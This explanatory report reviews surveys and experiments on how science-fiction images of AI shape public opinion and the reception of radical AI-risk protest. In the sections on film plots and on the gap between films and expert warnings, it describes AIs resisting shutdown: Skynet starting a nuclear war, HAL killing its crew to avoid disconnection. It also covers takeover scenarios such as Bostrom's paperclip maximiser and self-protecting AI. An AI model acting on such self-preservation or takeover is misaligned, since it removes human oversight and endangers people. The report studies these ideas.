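# Science-fiction and doomsday images of AI, and how radical protest about AI risk is interpreted

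## Why might a little-discussed issue still be a familiar one?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers have discussed it for decades, and the discussion reached a wide public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter, with Elon Musk among its signatories, called for a six-month pause in AI development. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google to speak more freely about the danger. Very large audiences had already seen machines turn on humanity in the films *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999).

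Some activists now protest about AI risk at the offices of AI companies. Radical protest is confrontational but nonviolent action, such as blockades, disruption of events and hunger strikes. A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing or its cause, which is called the radical flank effect. The direction of the effect may depend on the ideas about AI that onlookers already had when the protest began.

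### Salience, familiarity and knowledge

Salience is how important people rate an issue against other issues, or how readily it comes to mind as a public problem. Pollsters mainly measure it either by asking how much each item on a list matters or by asking an open question and counting the answers. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report from the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, pollsters asked US adults which problems they would like the government to work on in the coming year. They accepted up to five answers, so someone whose sixth worry is AI would not be counted as naming it.

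An issue is familiar if people already hold images, stories or beliefs about it, however little they care about it. Many people are familiar with an issue without knowing enough to say correctly what it is and how it works. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2019 British study, from three years before ChatGPT, in which about half of the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Associating AI with robots doesn't prove that those people feared extinction, but it suggests that they already had some image of AI.

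Use of AI has since spread much faster than understanding of it. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, two thirds of people report using AI regularly and intentionally, yet about half do not feel they understand it, or when and how organisations use it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed adults in 25 countries on how much they had heard or read about AI. HispanicAd's 2025 repost of the summary gives the median shares as 34% for "a lot", 47% for "a little" and 14% for nothing at all. These answers concern AI in general, so a person who has heard a lot about chatbots may have heard nothing about the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

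A person can be familiar with the idea of AI ending the world without it being their main worry about AI, and without knowing where the technology will lead. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, whose chief worry about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and remarked that people relate to it. He did not know where the technology would end up. Theusch is one man whom a reporter chose to quote, so his case is only an illustration.

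### Schemas, frames and assimilation

Psychologists call such a ready picture a schema when it comes with an organised set of expectations, held in memory, that people use to interpret something new. If a colleague says she went to a restaurant last night and left a small tip because the waiter was rude, her listeners will assume that she sat at a table, chose from a menu, ate and then paid, though she told them none of this. Their restaurant schema fills in these details, and a week later some listeners may be sure that she described the meal.

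People can fill in the details of a warning about AI in the same way. If someone hears that advanced AI could end human life and their nearest schema is a film, they may add armed robots, a machine that hates people and a moment when it wakes up. The speaker may have meant something quite different, such as a system without feelings that very competently pursues a badly chosen goal.

A frame, by contrast, is part of the message, a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its aspects and suggests what kind of thing it is. Activists can present AI as a product that needs safety testing, like an aircraft, or as a gamble that a few companies are taking with everyone else's lives. They choose the frame, but not the schema that a passer-by brings to it. Assimilation happens when a person interprets a new event as another instance of a schema he or she already holds. For example, an onlooker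 may see a hunger striker outside an office as a member of a doomsday sect, even if the striker's banner is about safety testing.

Fiction may supply many of these schemas because people judge new things by whatever examples come easily to mind, a habit known as the availability heuristic. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that history contains few examples of world-ending events, and fewer still caused by a new technology, so people turn to fictional ones. Experts do this too. Drezner notes that Ian Hogarth drew on *Jurassic Park* in a long warning about AI for the *Financial Times*. Drezner supports his argument about what people are likely to do with a few well-chosen cases, but he did not measure it. The argument does explain how people can already have images of a risk that has no precedent.

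### The blank-slate argument

A blank-slate issue is one on which people hold no prior image, so that the first message they meet forms their impression. If existential risk from AI were such an issue, radical protest would carry unusual weight. The argument goes like this:

1. Existential risk from AI is low in salience: few people name it as an important problem.
2. People therefore hold no view or image of it.
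3. For many of them, a radical protest will therefore be the first impression they get.
4. The protest can therefore either introduce the cause to the public or stigmatise it for a long time.

The claim about salience is largely right. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, and published the results in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without prompting, people ranked the use of AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. The paper's lead authors work for the foundation and want to find ways to mobilise the public, so they had little reason to play down public interest.

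AI has climbed since then, though not very far. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in a survey of 8,559 people, but found that no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. By October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI came 11th of 16 issues, and 84% called the economy very important. The share for AI was lower in an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, taken on 8–12 October and reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In that poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

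The two rankings use different lists and samples, so comparing them doesn't show that AI rose. On both lists, roughly seven in ten of the other issues ranked above AI. The best evidence of a rise is Blue Rose's comparison over time. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, an account of Blue Rose polling, goes further and claims that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Pew's October figures support this only for climate, with AI at 44%, environment and climate policy at 41%, gun policy at 45% and abortion at 46%.

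Survey results depend on the question asked as much as on the date. In June 2026 the British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, which ranked ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). People are more likely to name a future danger when asked about the years ahead than when asked about a vote next month, which favours concerns such as food prices. Much worry about AI may also be recorded under other issues, since a person who answers "unemployment" may be thinking of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one part of what makes life harder and less stable, rather than as a problem in itself. In the Seismic survey, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

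However, these figures don't show that people have no image of the issue. Low salience means only that other issues matter more to them, and people can picture many things they never worry about. Hardly anyone would name an asteroid strike among the five most urgent problems facing the government. Yet most adults could describe the flash, the wave and the dust-darkened sky in some detail, and much of their description would come from films.

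People may also give an issue little attention for reasons other than ignorance. They may have heard the warning and think the event unlikely, as Trippenbach and colleagues report from a number of surveys, or feel that nothing they do will make a difference. Trippenbach and colleagues add three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, so that fast progress in AI sounds far-fetched to them, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The evidence for these barriers comes from general psychology, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether they apply to AI extinction. But each barrier would allow someone to know the story well and still rank it low. Trippenbach and colleagues take popular familiarity for granted. They name *The Matrix*, *The Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* as the public's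 reference points for a loss of control, and they worry that such references make an AI takeover look like a matter for superheroes.

High concern can also exist alongside a low ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose own message test placed extinction warnings last, report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. This is weaker evidence of familiarity than it seems, because the question itself introduces the idea and saying yes takes no effort. Some of the 60% may never have thought about it before they were asked. To find out what people pictured beforehand, a researcher has to ask them to describe it in their own words.

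A narrower form of the blank-slate argument still holds. People may know the story of the machine uprising but nothing about the organisations that campaign on AI, so a protest would give them their first impression of the campaigners, though not of the danger. They may also treat the films as entertainment and never have formed an opinion about real AI policy. In either case they could still learn something from the protest, but they would already have some ideas about AI when they saw it.

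### Three hypotheses

There are, then, at least three accounts of how people take in a radical protest about AI.

On the fresh-impression hypothesis, people form their opinions after they encounter the protest. Public reaction should then depend mostly on how the activists behave, what they demand and how journalists describe them. Whether an onlooker grew up on science fiction should make little difference.

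The assimilation hypothesis is that onlookers fit the protest into something they already know. They may adopt a film-fantasy reading, in which the warning is something out of a movie and so isn't serious, or a doomsday-cult reading, in which the protesters are a sect that expects the end of the world. If so, we would expect people to credit the protesters with beliefs they never expressed, just as the colleague's listeners assumed there was a menu. We would also expect the same protest to mean different things to people familiar with different images.

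According to the replacement hypothesis, science-fiction and doomsday images did shape how people thought about AI, but real events are now replacing them. These events include job losses, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the security incidents of 2026, after which 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. If this is right, people who explain their fear of AI should increasingly cite real events, and a protester who mentions extinction should remind them of the news rather than of films.

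The accounts could each be true of different people. A 60-year-old who saw *The Terminator* in the cinema may well react differently to the same blockade than a 20-year-old who first met AI as a homework helper. But the accounts differ on what people had in mind before any protester spoke to them, which researchers can check.

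## Which stories about dangerous AI do people already know?

In many of the best-known films about dangerous AI, people give a machine control over something vital, such as a country's weapons or a spaceship. The machine begins to act independently and fights back when people try to stop it, and a few humans resist. Someone who has seen two or three of these films can guess most of the next one, so the shared plot works as a schema.

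### What the machines want

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes Skynet, a network of defence computers that the US military trusted to run everything. It became intelligent, saw all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war, then sent machines to hunt the survivors. A resistance led by John Connor defeats it in 2029, so Skynet sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before he is born. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains why Skynet started the war. It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It then attacks Russia, knowing that Russia will strike back at the United States. In both films, Skynet's motive is to survive.

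HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), controls one spaceship and threatens only its crew. After it reports a fault in an antenna, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole begin to suspect it is wrong. They go where they think HAL can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. HAL kills Poole, locks Bowman out of the ship and turns off the hibernating crew members' life support. Bowman forces his way back in through an airlock and removes HAL's modules one by one. HAL's motive is ambiguous in the film. It tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to put at risk, but it also faces being disconnected. The motive is clearer in Arthur C. Clarke's novel. There, HAL is supposed to report information accurately but has orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole, which it would no longer have to do if the crew were dead.

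In *The Matrix* (1999), humans have lost a war against machines. They blotted out the sun to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines now use human bodies as an energy source while keeping the captives' minds occupied in a simulated world. A programmer called Neo learns the truth and joins a small group of rebels.

The three motives are survival, a mission and a supply of energy. Hatred of people isn't the main motive in any of these films, though viewers who mostly remember the killing may well recall it as malicious.

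### Older versions of the story

The fear of dangerous AI is much older than the computer. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein creates an intelligent being, finds it horrifying and abandons it. He refuses to build the creature a mate because he fears a "race of devils" would spread over the Earth and endanger the human species, and his feud with the creature leads to his death. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants ban all machinery to stop it from developing further. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to Butler's novel in 1951 when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

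The word "robot" entered science fiction through Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.* and comes from a Slavonic word for forced labour. The play's robots are artificial servants who revolt and slaughter most of humanity, and in doing so lose the secret of making more robots.

Isaac Asimov, who was tired of this plot, called the fear of mechanical men it produced the "Frankenstein complex". The robots in his stories obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The robot manufacturers do all they can to reassure the public, but people made up their minds about robots before they met one, and they stay suspicious.

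### How many people know the stories

Older surveys suggest that most people had come across stories about dangerous AI years before ChatGPT. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 survey by the American broadcaster CBS News in which 19% of respondents said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* or *I, Robot*, so roughly four in five had seen at least one. They also cite a survey by Blumberg in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Blumberg's figure is harder to interpret because it combines three sources, and television includes the news.

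In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Asked where they learned about AI, 45% named social media, 42% television reports and commentaries, and 40% films or TV shows. Only 13% named their own experience of products that use AI.

The 13% must be well out of date, now that regular use of AI is so common, and films are probably a less important source of information than they were. But the share of people who know the plot of *The Terminator* is unlikely to have dropped much since 2016, because those who had seen it by then probably still remember it.

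Respondents also brought up the films in answers to open questions. One Australian was amazed by AI's potential but worried that it might also prove to be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". Another was afraid of "our future robot overlords", and an American asked whether nobody watched science fiction any more, since it always ended badly. However, most people didn't answer like this. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings or emotions came to mind at the phrase "artificial intelligence", 24% of respondents gave answers that were grouped as "futuristic". This group included every mention of robots, aliens, science fiction or a film title, but also every answer that simply called AI advanced.

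The darker associations also varied by country. About 30% of respondents in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave a worried answer, compared with 9% in India and 11% in Nigeria. Worried answers included fears about jobs and privacy, and the panels in India and Nigeria leaned towards people in cities, so the gap is weak evidence about films in particular. But a report that relied only on Western evidence could easily overstate how widespread the film schema is.

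In a British survey published in 2019, Stephen Cave and colleagues asked people to respond to eight dominant narratives about AI. Kelley and colleagues report that a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement. This doesn't show that people already knew the stories, since someone can be alarmed by a story they are hearing for the first time. Cave and colleagues also argue that the stories common in the English-speaking West tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. Newspapers are not an obvious source of the pessimism, since an analysis of *The New York Times*, also cited by Kelley and colleagues, found that its coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

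### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys can count who has seen a film, but they are poor at showing what people take from it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They wanted lay people, so they excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

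The interviewers first asked the students what they associated with AI and robots. They then asked them to imagine a very good and a very bad future, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen. This lets Vicsek and Pinter distinguish what people can picture from what they believe, which a poll on whether AI is a threat can't do.

Fifty of the 60 students referred to science fiction without a prompt from the interviewer. Only eight said that it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had also brought it up unprompted. This looks like strong evidence that people have these stories in mind whether or not they admit it, but a person can mention a film to illustrate a thought that came from somewhere else. The students had also been asked to imagine a terrible future with robots in it, which would make almost anyone think of films. This probably explains much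 of the gap between the 50 in 60 here and the fewer than one in four in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, which asked only about feelings. People seem to know the images already but to use them mainly when the conversation turns to catastrophe, as it does in a protest about extinction.

About a third of the students used a film as shorthand. Asked to describe a negative future, one answered "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Vicsek and Pinter take the idea of shorthand from earlier British research, in which focus groups on new technologies used fiction more as a metaphor than as a source of facts. They think films played a larger role for their own students, supplying a whole structure of plots, turning points and recognisable characters that makes some futures easy to think about and others hard.

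The structure also reaches people who never saw the films. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, and most could name no more than one or two titles. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one man said. A woman who didn't watch the genre had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. Another student described a world in flames, a civil war between humans and robots and then a robot dictatorship, and said it was probably from some film whose title he didn't know. Figures on who has seen which film, like the 19% in the CBS survey, may understate how many people know the plot.

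### Vivid disasters and vague good futures

The students were much worse at describing a good future. Many hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but they said so briefly and in general terms. The most common theme was ease, such as robots that wash the dishes, cook and clean, or a house that obeys spoken commands. These are small extensions of the present. The bad futures contained sentient machines, uprisings and the collapse of civilisation. Fiction has friendly machines too, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, but only a few positive examples came up in the 60 interviews, among them *Star Wars* and *Her*.

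Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. One gave the sensible reason that a world where everyone is happy has less drama, so fewer people write stories about it. A smaller group found the positive future easier. Some of them said they wanted it to happen, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect a little wishful thinking, though this is hard to prove or rule out from an interview.

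People can picture a disaster without expecting one. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. The usual view was that the films contain some truth but exaggerate it enormously. One woman mentioned *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* and said that, on reflection, she didn't believe it would happen like that, "but the first image that comes to my mind is this". Her answer bears on the blank-slate argument because she could not approach the subject without the film version, even though she had rejected it.

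The students who thought the dark scenarios might partly come true generally placed them 100 to 200 years ahead. This could explain why AI catastrophe is so familiar yet ranks so low among people's concerns. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research in which distant threats motivate people less to act now, though they did not measure their own students' willingness to act. If this explanation is right, campaigners who warn of extinction within a decade don't need to introduce the idea of extinction, but they will find it hard to convince people that it could happen so soon.

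A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they had become more positive about AI themselves. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect and infer that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble a film plot. The inference is plausible, but the students were criticising films, and nobody showed them a real warning to see how they would respond.

### Before and after ChatGPT

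The second group of interviews allows a rough test of the replacement hypothesis that real events are taking over from the films. In 2021–22 many students had no direct experience of advanced AI. Several mentioned only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and students often relied mainly on science fiction to picture the future. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, and more often said they relied less on films. They had also largely stopped assuming that machines could never make art.

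Some students thought the speed of progress partly confirmed the films, and wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently. Others thought that using the tools had shown how exaggerated the films were. Students in both groups still turned to science fiction when they had to imagine a bad future.

The comparison supports a weak form of the replacement hypothesis, in which personal experience joins the films as a source of ideas and partly replaces them. It can't support much more, because Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, they don't report how the 50 who mentioned science fiction divide between the two groups, and part of the evidence for the change is the students' own account of what influenced them. The last interviews also took place in February 2025, well before the security incidents of 2026.

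The sample is narrow in other ways too. Sixty students in one capital city can't represent a country, let alone several. Young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others, and they have probably grown up with more dystopian stories than their grandparents did. The Hungarian setting matters less than one might expect, because Hollywood dominates popular culture there and no student mentioned a local story. A retired person in Hungary, or a student in Nigeria, might answer differently. The interviews were about AI and robots, so they provide no direct evidence of how the same students would see someone chained to the door of an AI company.

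### How the film plot differs from the warning

Researchers who fear an AI takeover mostly describe something unlike the films. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank, reviews the scholarly case for a "singularity", a point at which intelligence far beyond the present human level brings a sharp break in history. He writes that nearly all serious versions of the idea exclude a robot uprising. He thinks a machine is very unlikely to turn hostile spontaneously, because it would have to acquire human traits such as malice for no reason. He also dismisses the motive in *The Matrix*, where machines farm people for energy, because a human body yields about as much electricity as a potato but costs far more to farm.

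Eden says the danger comes from indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. A far more intelligent machine could treat humans the same way. He quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligent machine the top goal of making paperclips. The machine begins to turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories, and people die because they are in the way.

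The course of events differs as much as the motive. Skynet fights humans for decades and loses. Some scholars expect a real takeover to succeed or fail quickly. They also expect that a very capable machine would have little use for humanoid robots with guns, since a germ weapon would kill more people with less effort. Someone who relies on the film plot may expect to see the enemy coming and have time to organise a resistance. On that view, halting AI development now, when no machine has turned on anyone, makes little sense. But if a takeover would be quick, the only good time to act is before anyone builds the machine, which is when Butler's characters acted.

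Popular culture does contain stories that would prepare an audience fairly well for the researchers' argument. Skynet fights because its operators try to switch it off, and Eden reports that some theorists, including Bostrom, think an advanced AI might come to protect itself even if nobody programmed it to. The central computer in *I, Robot* (2004) takes control of people to keep them safe, which is close to the sort of misunderstood goal that worries Bostrom. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two defence computers set out to prevent war, as their makers intended, and do it by seizing control of the world. Eden also praises *2001* and *Ex Machina* for their subtler and more rational machines. But when the students in Budapest had to imagine the worst, many of them thought first of *The Terminator*.

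## Do killer-robot stories change what people think about AI?

People can know the plot of *The Terminator* without it changing their opinions about AI, so researchers testing the effect of such stories have to compare people who differ in their exposure to them but are otherwise alike. Much of this research concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding to fire. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of using popular films to scare the public.

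### Reminding people of the films

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey experiment published in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half of the respondents got the film questions first, as a prime to bring the films to mind before they gave an opinion. Young and Carpenter also tested whether people were more hostile to the weapons when they were called "killer robots" rather than given a neutral name.

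Young and Carpenter report in a summary for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, that neither change shifted opinion in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than other respondents did, and opposed them even more if they had answered the film questions first. Only the most devoted fans reacted this way. Young and Carpenter call the effect on fans strong, but their summary gives no figure for it.

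This pattern makes sense if a schema affects a judgement only when it contains something relevant to that judgement. A casual viewer may remember little more than a metal skeleton with red eyes, which doesn't help them decide whether an army should let a machine choose its targets. A fan has seen many versions of the plot and has learned to expect that the generals will trust the machine, it will misjudge who the enemy is and nobody will be able to switch it off. A list of film titles brings this to mind just before the fan answers. If that is right, familiarity alone has little effect on people's judgements, because nearly everyone has an image of the killer robot but only a minority have enough detail to draw a conclusion from it.

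Young and Carpenter could randomise the reminder but not how many films people had already watched. The difference between fans who got the reminder and fans who didn't is therefore decent evidence that the reminder had an effect, but the difference between fans and everyone else could have many causes. The reminder may also have worked by prompting people to answer as the science-fiction fans they consider themselves to be, rather than by bringing plots to mind. And an effect that appears only in a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears in the full sample.

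The lack of an effect on everyone else is ambiguous too. No group in the experiment had grown up without these films, so if the films had already shaped most people's opinions, a list of titles would have had no further effect. Respondents' explanations of their views partly answer this. Only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike the weapons themselves and would do so without the films. However, people often forget where they got an idea, so the films may have influenced some respondents more than they realise.

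### What the name did for campaigners

Carpenter had already tested the name in 2013, when the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens for her how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a question about weapons in dry military language, and half read one about "lethal robots". A second question, about a campaign for a ban, used either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Carpenter reports on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons either way, nearly 40% of them strongly. With 500 people per wording, a difference of up to about six points could arise by chance, so she could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

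Carpenter was responding to Gregory McNeal, who had written in *Forbes* that the campaigners were using scare tactics. A reader of her post raised the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both ideas and that the name didn't seem to have much effect either way.

Even if the name neither frightened people nor put them off, it may have helped activists attract journalists. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in spring 2013, a few months after Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events. People in the campaign had already told her that the name was mainly a way to interest journalists, and she thought it had worked.

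Journalists took up the science-fiction imagery. *The Economist* ran a piece called "Terminator or Robocop?", a *Wall Street Journal* blog ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", and news outlets illustrated articles about the treaty with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Campaigners used the imagery too. In 2014 Mary Wareham wrote a post for the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The imagery gave reporters pictures for their articles and helped the campaign get coverage.

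The evidence that the name caused the coverage comes from the impressions of Carpenter and the people she spoke to, not from a count of articles with and without the name. But it suggests that a film image can draw attention to a cause, and perhaps raise its salience, without changing anyone's opinion of it. That was enough for a campaign whose position most Americans already shared. Activists who warn of human extinction from AI also need people to believe that it could happen, and attention alone won't achieve that.

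### When context does change the answers

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that opposition to killer robots depends on context (Horowitz 2016). He put a version of Carpenter's question to a new sample and gave some respondents extra information, for example that the weapons would protect US troops or would work better than the alternatives. Without this information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. With it, support rose.

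This mattered for international law because Human Rights Watch had appealed to the Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which refers to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases the law doesn't yet cover. Horowitz thought it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, because people's views could still change.

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that researchers can get almost any answer they want by asking leading questions. Horowitz had given his respondents only reasons to like the weapons. If she had asked people to imagine robots that slaughtered civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to object. She thought it was better to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers in their own words. When she had done this, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their own country's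 soldiers.

Horowitz replied that few people know or care much about autonomous weapons, so a plain question records an instinctive reaction that may not survive a real debate. Even a plain question has a frame, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for reasons unrelated to autonomy. He had left out a scenario in which autonomous weapons performed worse than others because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. Carpenter responded that she had no objection to survey experiments as such, but that he had asked people to ignore their consciences and then drawn a conclusion about the public conscience.

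Carpenter has the stronger legal argument, since people's willingness to make exceptions when soldiers' lives are at stake is weak evidence of their principles. But Horowitz's finding that opinions can change matters more for the blank-slate argument. His respondents learned something about what the weapons would do, whereas the name "killer robots" gave Carpenter's respondents no new information. People can vividly picture a killer robot without having a settled opinion about real ones, so the first good argument they hear could easily sway them.

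### Pictures of Skynet

Autonomous weapons are only one use of AI, and an AI takeover is a different danger. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested attitudes to AI in general, using pictures from the films. NORC surveyed 1,936 US adults for the study in March 2020. Respondents read a hopeful sentence about AI making people safer and improving lives, a warning that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither.

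Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned each respondent to see one of three sets of pictures or none. One set showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and another showed two friendly real robots. The third showed Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the murderous AI in an *Avengers* film. Respondents then gave their views on developing AI, public funding for AI research and a ban. Bingaman and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

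The film pictures had no significant effect on their own, and the sentences had a small one. Support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the warning, which mentioned the end of humanity, but neither group differed significantly from the 2.50 of people who read no sentence. The pictures mattered only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning next to the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence next to the voice assistants. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that when a picture and a sentence have similar meanings, each helps people interpret the other.

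The gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of 16 groups, each with roughly 120 people, and it doesn't isolate what Skynet added to the warning. Across the whole experiment, the combinations of text and picture explained only about 1% of the variation in support. Respondents saw the material only once, and some may not have recognised Skynet's logo. Support for AI is also an imperfect measure of fear, since someone who is worried about AI might want more public money for research into it.

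Even so, the result resembles the one for science-fiction fans. In both experiments, the film image had little effect on people in general but some effect on those also exposed to a similar message, through either years of watching the genre or a written warning.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Bingaman's group later used the same survey to see whether science-fiction viewers changed their minds over time (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). NORC interviewed 1,205 of the original respondents again in September and October 2020.

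In the first round, NORC asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned a danger and 11% a piece of science fiction, though only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named *The Terminator* or Skynet. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to mention a danger.

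Respondents who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive of AI as other people with similar characteristics and habits, with a difference of 0.03 points on the same scale from 0 to 4. Those who mentioned a danger scored 0.26 points lower. Some of the people who first thought of a film had friendly machines in mind, such as Data from *Star Trek*, but many named menacing ones. These people seem to have associated the film with AI without basing their opinion of AI on it.

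How often people watched science fiction did not predict their support for AI in March or how that support had changed by the autumn. It did matter in combination with how often they followed technology news and how often they talked about new technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, Brewer and colleagues' model predicted a score of 2.89 for regular science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among those who never followed such news, the scores were almost the same (2.40 and 2.33). Fans who regularly talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65).

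Brewer and colleagues offer an explanation for each result. Of 114 stories about AI in major US outlets in 2020, 55% presented it as a form of progress and 33% as a danger, so fans who followed the news may have learned to see the frightening films as exaggerated. A murderous computer is a better topic of conversation than a helpful one, so fans who talked a lot may have rehearsed the frightening stories. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of the combinations of being a fan with following the news or talking, which explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes. But if the explanations are right, the same film can make people more or less positive about AI depending on what they read and whom they talk to, and darker news would reverse the effect found among fans who followed the news.

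Watching science fiction is associated with support for some technologies as well as worry about their effects. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 people in the United States about AI image generators. Those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to think the generators would take jobs. In another US survey, of 1,015 adults in February 2024, frequent viewers were more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, even though television has shown uploaded minds being imprisoned and tortured. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4. The increase was 0.16 points for transforming other planets so that humans could live there.

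### Who chooses to watch

People choose what they watch, which makes these surveys hard to interpret. Someone who already fears AI may seek out films that match the fear, and a survey would then make it look as though the films had caused it. Someone else may watch science fiction and support AI because they love gadgets. If a population contains many people of both kinds, the two tendencies may cancel out and leave no overall relationship between viewing and support. Brewer and colleagues found no overall relationship in 2020.

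Brewer and colleagues interviewed the same people twice and compared those who had held similar attitudes in March, so an existing fear of AI can't by itself explain why those people differed in the autumn. They also controlled for age, education, politics, religious attendance and overall television viewing. They could not rule out every hidden cause, such as a general curiosity about technology that might lead someone both to watch science fiction and to grow fonder of AI over the summer.

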